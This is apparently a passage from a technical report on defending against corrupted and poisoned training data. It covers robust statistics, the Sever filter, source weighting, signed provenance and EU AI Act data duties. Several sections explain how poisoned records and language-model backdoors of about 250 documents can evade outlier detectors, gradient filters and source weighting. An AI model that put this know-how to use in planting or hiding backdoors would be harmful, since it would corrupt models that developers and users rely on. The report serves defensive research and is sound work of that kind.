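A gentler option is to limit each record's influence instead of deleting it. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (Kim and Jung, 2025) describes a method that takes the difference between every pair of records, either shortens the long differences or scales all differences to the same length, and runs PCA on the result. Using differences avoids estimating the centre first. For a broad family of distributions that includes the bell curve, this gives the same axes as ordinary PCA on clean data. The method then adds random noise so that the published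 axes reveal little about any one person. In the paper's simulations, it recovered the main axes better than existing methods when the data were contaminated or had heavy tails.

Capping keeps unusual people in the analysis, but it protects mainly against records far from the rest. In the table with 10,000 features, a planted record is about 141 from a good one, which is also the typical distance between two good records. Scaling the differences to the same length therefore changes almost nothing, and the planted direction still has about 100 times the variance of any other. Methods that preserve the influence of small groups can also preserve the influence of a well-designed attack.

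### Filtering gradients

Most developers want a trained model and not an average. A record affects a model through its gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that record better. In linear regression, with features x, true answer y and weights w, the gradient is

x(w·x − y),

the features multiplied by the prediction error. Random pushes mostly cancel, as Rolnick and colleagues found, and *Sever*, the outlier-removal method by Diakonikolas and colleagues, exploits this. Corrupted records that change the model must have large gradients that point in a similar direction.

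A developer using Sever first trains the model in the usual way, then calculates the gradient of every record and subtracts the average gradient. As with the filter, the developer then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the records that lie farthest along it, and retrains the model on the rest. If the good records' gradients have limited variance in every direction, the remaining error is again of order √ε and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For a neural network, however, the guarantee is only that training stops at a point where the average gradient on good data is close to zero, and the model at that point may still be poor.

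A simpler idea is to remove the records that the model fits worst. This often fails because corrupted records can shift the model until it fits them better than it fits the good ones. Co-Teaching had the same weakness when many wrong labels followed one pattern.

The researchers demonstrated this with an attack on linear regression. The fitted weights depend on a sum over all records of each record's features multiplied by its answer. The attacker calculates this sum for the good data and adds records whose sum is the exact negative, so the total is zero and the model predicts zero for everything. On a dataset of 4,084 chemical compounds, used to predict a measure of drug activity, most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they mostly removed good records, which made the bad ones more influential.

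The main results, from 2019, compare Sever with six alternatives, including doing nothing. The spam test used a linear classifier trained on 4,137 emails, each with 5,116 features.

| Test | Clean data | Sever | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1% corrupted (share of emails misclassified) | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug activity, 10% corrupted (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

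The spam figures are for the attack that hurt each method most. About 41 planted emails more than doubled the error even with Sever, though every alternative did much worse. On the drug data, Sever did modestly better than the best alternative. When the attackers added only a few records to that data, all the methods beat a model trained on the original data, apparently because the methods removed some natural outliers.

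These results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers supplied the number of corrupted records and tuned one setting of the models on clean data, and a real developer could do neither. They also removed more than 1% of the emails, the share that was corrupted, because an attacker might put every bad email into the smaller class. If that class had held a fifth of the emails, the rule would have discarded 5% of each class to catch the corrupted 1%.

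### Attacks designed to pass

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design records to get past it. Koh and colleagues (2018) showed how to do this for several common outlier detectors. The spam test used their attack with 96 different settings, and each alternative failed against at least one of them, although no single setting defeated every alternative.

Sever also had trouble when the planted share rose to 3%. Its error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but was much higher for the other six, reaching 13.5% in the worst case. In those six, the model at first classified some of the planted emails correctly, so they had no gradient and Sever could not detect them. After two rounds of filtering had removed other planted emails, the model began to misclassify the remaining ones, which then distorted it. A third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less for all six.

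The researchers could tell they needed a third round because they knew which emails they had planted and had a clean test set. A developer with neither would have had to guess whether to run another round. The researchers also generated their attacks with a method designed to beat older detectors, searching its settings for the ones that hurt Sever most. An attack designed against Sever might do more harm, within the limits of the theorem.

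Those limits hold only if the clean data satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The researchers point out that real data often vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in the rest. In genetic data, the directions with the most variance usually reflect ancestry. A filter designed for data with similar variance in every direction would first remove the people at the extremes of those directions, and might never detect a laboratory error as faint as the difference between capture kits in Wickland and colleagues' data.

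### Planted text

Backdoors pose a different problem because they barely move any average. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant one in a language model. Suppose a training set has 100 million documents, and a developer represents each one by 10,000 numbers that behave like the features in the first example. If the 250 planted documents all lie 100 units from the centre in the same direction, they move the average by 0.00025 and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to 1.025. Even without them, chance would produce a variance of about 1.02 in some direction.

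The filter would stop there and return an accurate estimate of the average, as the theorem guarantees, but it would leave the backdoor intact. The search is even harder in real text, because differences between languages, subjects and computer code produce far more variance than a few planted documents could.

Looking only at documents that contain the trigger would make the planted ones stand out. But if nobody else uses the trigger, every document in that group is planted, and a robust method has no clean majority to rely on. The developer would also have to know which rare string to examine, and many strings in the collection, such as surnames and product codes, can be just as rare.

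Even if a very good detector ranked all 250 planted documents among the most suspicious 0.1%, the developer would still have 100,000 documents to check, or 400 for each planted one. Deleting all 100,000 would be easier, but it could remove much of the text in a small language or an unusual dialect, just as the filter removed the Turkish records.

Sever is hard to apply in this setting. Its published tests used linear models and a few thousand records. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the gradients of 100 million documents would contain 1.3 × 10¹⁸ numbers, so a developer would have to compress them drastically or examine only a sample. Once a model has learned a planted response, it predicts that response well, so the documents containing it may have small gradients, like the hidden emails in the spam test.

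Detection also depends on the kind of text planted. Random tokens after a trigger look strange, so a check on the quality of each passage might catch them. The fluent claims about companies that Graf and colleagues planted would be harder to catch. Nothing in a document that praises one car maker marks it as planted, because plenty of honest people write such things.

Developers can paraphrase all the text instead of searching for the corrupted documents. In Graf and colleagues' test, paraphrasing left a trigger word in only 6.7% of documents. At that rate, an attacker would have to get about 3,700 documents through the other filters for 250 to keep the trigger. However, paraphrasing doesn't reveal which documents were planted, and false claims in plain language mostly survive it.

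### When most records are affected

All these methods rely on most records being correct, so they don't help when a batch effect alters every sample or a faulty machine produced half of the readings.

In such cases, an algorithm can still narrow down the possibilities by returning a list of candidate answers instead of one. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite work by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) that tolerates far more corruption this way. For the two clinics whose blood pressure machines disagree by 5 mm Hg, the list would contain one average for each machine. Choosing between them requires information from outside the table, such as a few readings from an instrument that someone has checked.

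## What do known sources and a small trusted dataset add?

A few readings from a checked instrument can show which of the two clinics' blood pressure machines is wrong. Knowing which source supplied each row also helps, because a developer can then judge whole sources instead of single records.

### When most of the data may be wrong

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied tables in which the honest records may be a minority. If honest records make up a fifth of a table and an adversary controls the rest, the adversary can build four imitations of the honest records, each the same size and shape but with a different average. The table then contains five equal groups with nothing to show which is honest, so a learner that has to give a single answer can only guess. The adversary can't do this when most records are honest, because it has too few records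 for a full-sized imitation.

The learner could instead return a short list of answers, which Charikar and colleagues call list-decodable learning. In the example, a list of the five averages includes the right one. The list can stay short because a table can hold at most five separate groups that each make up a fifth of it. Placing the bad records differently doesn't help the adversary much, because records close to the honest ones barely change the answer and records far from them look different enough for the learner to separate.

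The answers become less accurate as the honest share falls. If a share g ≤ 1/2 of the records is honest, and the standard deviation of those records is at most σ in every direction, the best answer on the list has an error on the order of σ/√g, ignoring logarithmic factors. σ/√g is about 2σ when a fifth of the records are honest and 10σ when 1% are.

The learner needs verified records to choose from the list. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but it also depends on how far apart the answers are. Suppose the two clinics' averages differ by 5 mm Hg and patients' pressures have a standard deviation of 15. About 100 readings from new patients, taken with a checked instrument, would identify the right average 95% of the time. The average of those 100 readings would itself have a typical error of 1.5 mm Hg, compared with 0.2 for the average of the good clinic's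 5,000 readings. A small verified sample therefore lets the learner use the more accurate average from a much larger one.

### Comparing a source with the reference data

Charikar and colleagues treat the untrusted records as a single pile. Konstantinov and Lampert use the sources as well, giving each one a weight that depends on how much it differs from the reference dataset. They define this difference, d, as the largest gap in error that any candidate model shows between the source and the reference data:

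d = max |error on the source − error on the reference data|.

The clinic that uses 0 for "sick" and 1 for "healthy" would have a very large d, because a model that gets 5% of the reference data wrong would get about 95% of that clinic's records wrong, a gap of 0.9. A difference that doesn't affect any candidate model's error, such as the font on a form, adds nothing to d.

Checking every candidate model would take too long, so for tasks with two classes, the researchers search by training a classifier instead. They reverse the source's labels, combine its records with the reference data and train on both. A model that fits both is right about the reference data and wrong about the source's actual labels, so d is large. If the two datasets agree, no model can fit both, because the reversed labels contradict the reference labels.

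A hospital can do this calculation itself if the developer sends it the reference data, so patients' records never have to leave the hospital. Because a dishonest hospital could report a false d, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using secure hardware to ensure the calculation is correct.

### Choosing the weights

The method chooses weights α₁, α₂ and so on, which add up to 1, to minimise

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

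where mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The sum on the left is small when the heavily weighted sources resemble the reference data. The square root reflects random error, and it is smallest when every record counts equally. The setting λ controls the balance between them.

Suppose clinics A and B each supply 1,000 records and λ is 1. The value of d is 0 for clinic A and 0.02 for clinic B.

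| Weight on clinic B | Σ αᵢdᵢ | √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0224 | 0.0324 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.0300 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0316 | 0.0316 |

The best weight for clinic B is a quarter. It would be a half if clinic B's d were 0, and zero if it were 0.2. The best weight is zero whenever d exceeds λ/√m, where m is the number of records from clinic A, so a developer with more good data has less to gain from adding flawed data. The limit is 0.032 here, but it would be 0.003 if clinic A supplied 100,000 records.

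The developer tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best on held-out parts of the reference data. A very large λ amounts to pooling all the records. A λ of zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the reference data, or on the reference data itself if the developer includes it as a source.

The d of 0.02 in the example would be hard to measure. With 100 reference records, the measured error of a single model can be off by about 0.05 by chance, and reducing this to 0.01 would take about 2,500 records. Because d is the largest gap over many models, chance tends to inflate it further. Since the weights add up to 1, this inflation changes them only if it is uneven across sources. Konstantinov and Lampert found that fairly small reference sets worked in their experiments, but left open how the benefit depends on the size of the set.

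### Reviews and animal photographs

The researchers tested the method on classifying reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. Each product in turn was the target, with 100 of its reviews as reference data and 500 for testing. Each of the other products supplied 100 reviews.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 0.289 |
| Each product's data normalised separately, then pooled | 0.298 |
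| Reference data only | 0.301 |
| All data pooled | 0.312 |
| Medians of separately trained models | 0.325 to 0.329 |

Nobody had tampered with these reviews. Pooling the 100 reference reviews with 95,600 reviews of other products made the model worse, because people use different words to praise a novel and a USB drive. With the sources weighted, the extra reviews improved the model by a modest 1.2 percentage points.

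In another experiment, the researchers divided 30,000 animal photographs at random into 60 groups of 500. They kept one group as reference data and corrupted up to all 59 of the others. They used six kinds of corruption, such as shuffling the labels, blurring the images or swapping red and blue. The models had to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether an animal is black, which made 510 combinations of attribute and corruption.

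With 30 corrupted sources, weighting did significantly better than pooling in 370 of the 510 combinations. With all 59 corrupted, it did so in 484, and it matched the model trained only on reference data in all 510. Compared with seven alternatives, weighting was significantly worse only once in more than 25,000 comparisons. That count may slightly understate its losses, because a difference counted as significant only if it exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations over 100 runs, so a small but consistent loss would have counted as a tie. The clean groups were also random samples of the same collection as the reference data, whereas hospitals differ from one another even when their data is uncorrupted.

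### Bad records in mostly honest sources

The researchers repeated the animal experiment, corrupting only some of the images in each bad source. Three of their settings had the same total number of corrupted images.

| Corrupted sources | Share of each source corrupted | Corrupted images | Weighting significantly better than pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 5,000 | 115 of 510 |
| 20 | 50% | 5,000 | 82 of 510 |
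| 50 | 20% | 5,000 | 1 of 510 |

When the bad images were spread over 50 sources, weighting had almost no advantage, because no source stood out. By definition, a source's true d can't exceed the share of its records that are bad, provided the rest match the reference data. A clinic with 0.1% planted records therefore has a true d of at most 0.001, and in the example with two clinics it would still get about 49% of the weight. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor could go unnoticed in any large source.

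The method also relies on the source labels. If a developer treats each website as a source, a planted comment counts as the site owner's text, and a page posted by the new owner of an expired domain may count as the previous owner's. Treating comments as separate sources would help, but smaller sources are harder to judge. With 25 records, chance can change a model's measured error by about 0.1.

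Errors in the reference data can reverse the method's effect. If the longevity researchers had taken their reference samples from the faulty chip, sources with the same fault would have looked trustworthy and clean sources would have looked suspicious. A correct reference set can also cause harm if it covers too narrow a population. With a reference set of white British volunteers, the method could give little weight to accurate African data, even though a model meant for both populations needs that data. A low weight means only that a source differs from the reference data, as the reviews of USB drives differed from the reviews of novels.

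### Source weights in language models

Developers of language models also weight their sources, though often by trial and error or by judgement. Benchmark tasks then largely take the place of a reference dataset. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, whose developers trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on each source and scored it on a set of tasks. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality, so the developers set the weights by hand. They used scientific papers from one archive six times, but only a quarter of the text from a library of books on biodiversity.

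Repeating a source also repeats anything planted in it. The developers trained on their openly licensed pages from Common Crawl six times, so 42 documents planted among those pages would appear 252 times. That might be enough for a backdoor if repeated copies work as well as different documents.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of data mixtures for a Japanese model, using versions with 7.7 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens each. Sampling every source in proportion to its size would have made the text 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. The developers increased the share of Japanese and selected text for quality, but they had to balance quality against variety because using fewer sources gives the model less distinct information. The setting λ controls a similar trade-off in Konstantinov and Lampert's formula.

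Some methods calculate the weights automatically. *XDoGE* (2025) assigns weights to subject areas within each language and adds them up to get the language's weight. This avoids giving a subject far more weight than its supply of text can support.

Knowing how a source was produced can reveal problems with it. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, machine-translated instructions had made an earlier version worse, so the developers used only about 1.5 billion of the 8.8 billion tokens of translated Tamil available. They also read samples from their sources and removed one source entirely because placeholders had replaced its numbers and English words. A person could spot this fault in a few pages, but reading samples is unlikely to turn up a few hundred planted documents among millions.

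Weighting sources also requires records that someone can check later. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a Portuguese model, reports storing every portion of the cleaned data with its source, a language tag for each document and a quality score. But general web text makes up 73% of that corpus, and the label "web" gives little information about who wrote a page.

### Signed records of origin

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK recommend much stricter records in *AI Data Security* (2025). Whoever supplies a dataset should add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Anyone who later changes the data should sign the new version. A ledger that allows additions but not edits should record the history, and developers should check the database's certificate before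 each training run. If the check fails, they should stop training and look for changes.

A signature shows who supplied a file and, like a checksum, that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It can't reveal errors or sabotage from before then. If a clinic's machine reads 5 mm Hg too high, all its wrong readings can still carry valid signatures. The agencies similarly say that content credentials, which are signed information about a media file's origin and editing, can't establish whether the content is true.

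The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data contain no known corruption, but such a certificate is only as reliable as the supplier's checks. Ordinary documentation may be more useful against accidental errors. If the longevity paper had stated how many centenarians and controls were tested on each chip, reviewers could have seen the imbalance before publication. When someone finds a fault later, good records also show which data it affected and which models need retraining.

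Some of the agencies' other advice is weaker. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' results suggest this would do little against some backdoors. The agencies also advise treating slow changes in a model's performance as natural drift and abrupt ones as a likely attack. But one of their examples of drift, a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt.

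If an organisation can't check web-crawled data thoroughly, the agencies advise it not to use the data until there are better ways to establish trust. Few language model developers could follow that advice, since they get most of their text from the web.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Under Article 10, developers must manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This duty covers the data's origin, collection and labelling (activemind.legal, *Article 10*). The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*), as well as sufficiently free of errors and complete (INNOQ, *Article 10 — Data and Data Governance*).

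If developers had a duty to track where their data came from, they would have the source labels they need to weight and test data by source. The duty to use representative data is relevant to the problem of mixed populations. Neither duty makes a faulty chip or a planted document easier to recognise.

Checking a model on each population can require sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets developers process such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, are not enough. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to developers of systems that are not high-risk, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

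Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists data poisoning among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. Under the amendment, a system that meets certain conditions in the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

Neither article applies yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU law already regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these dates cover the part of the Act that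 contains both articles. The European Union says it made the changes partly because technical standards were being prepared late.
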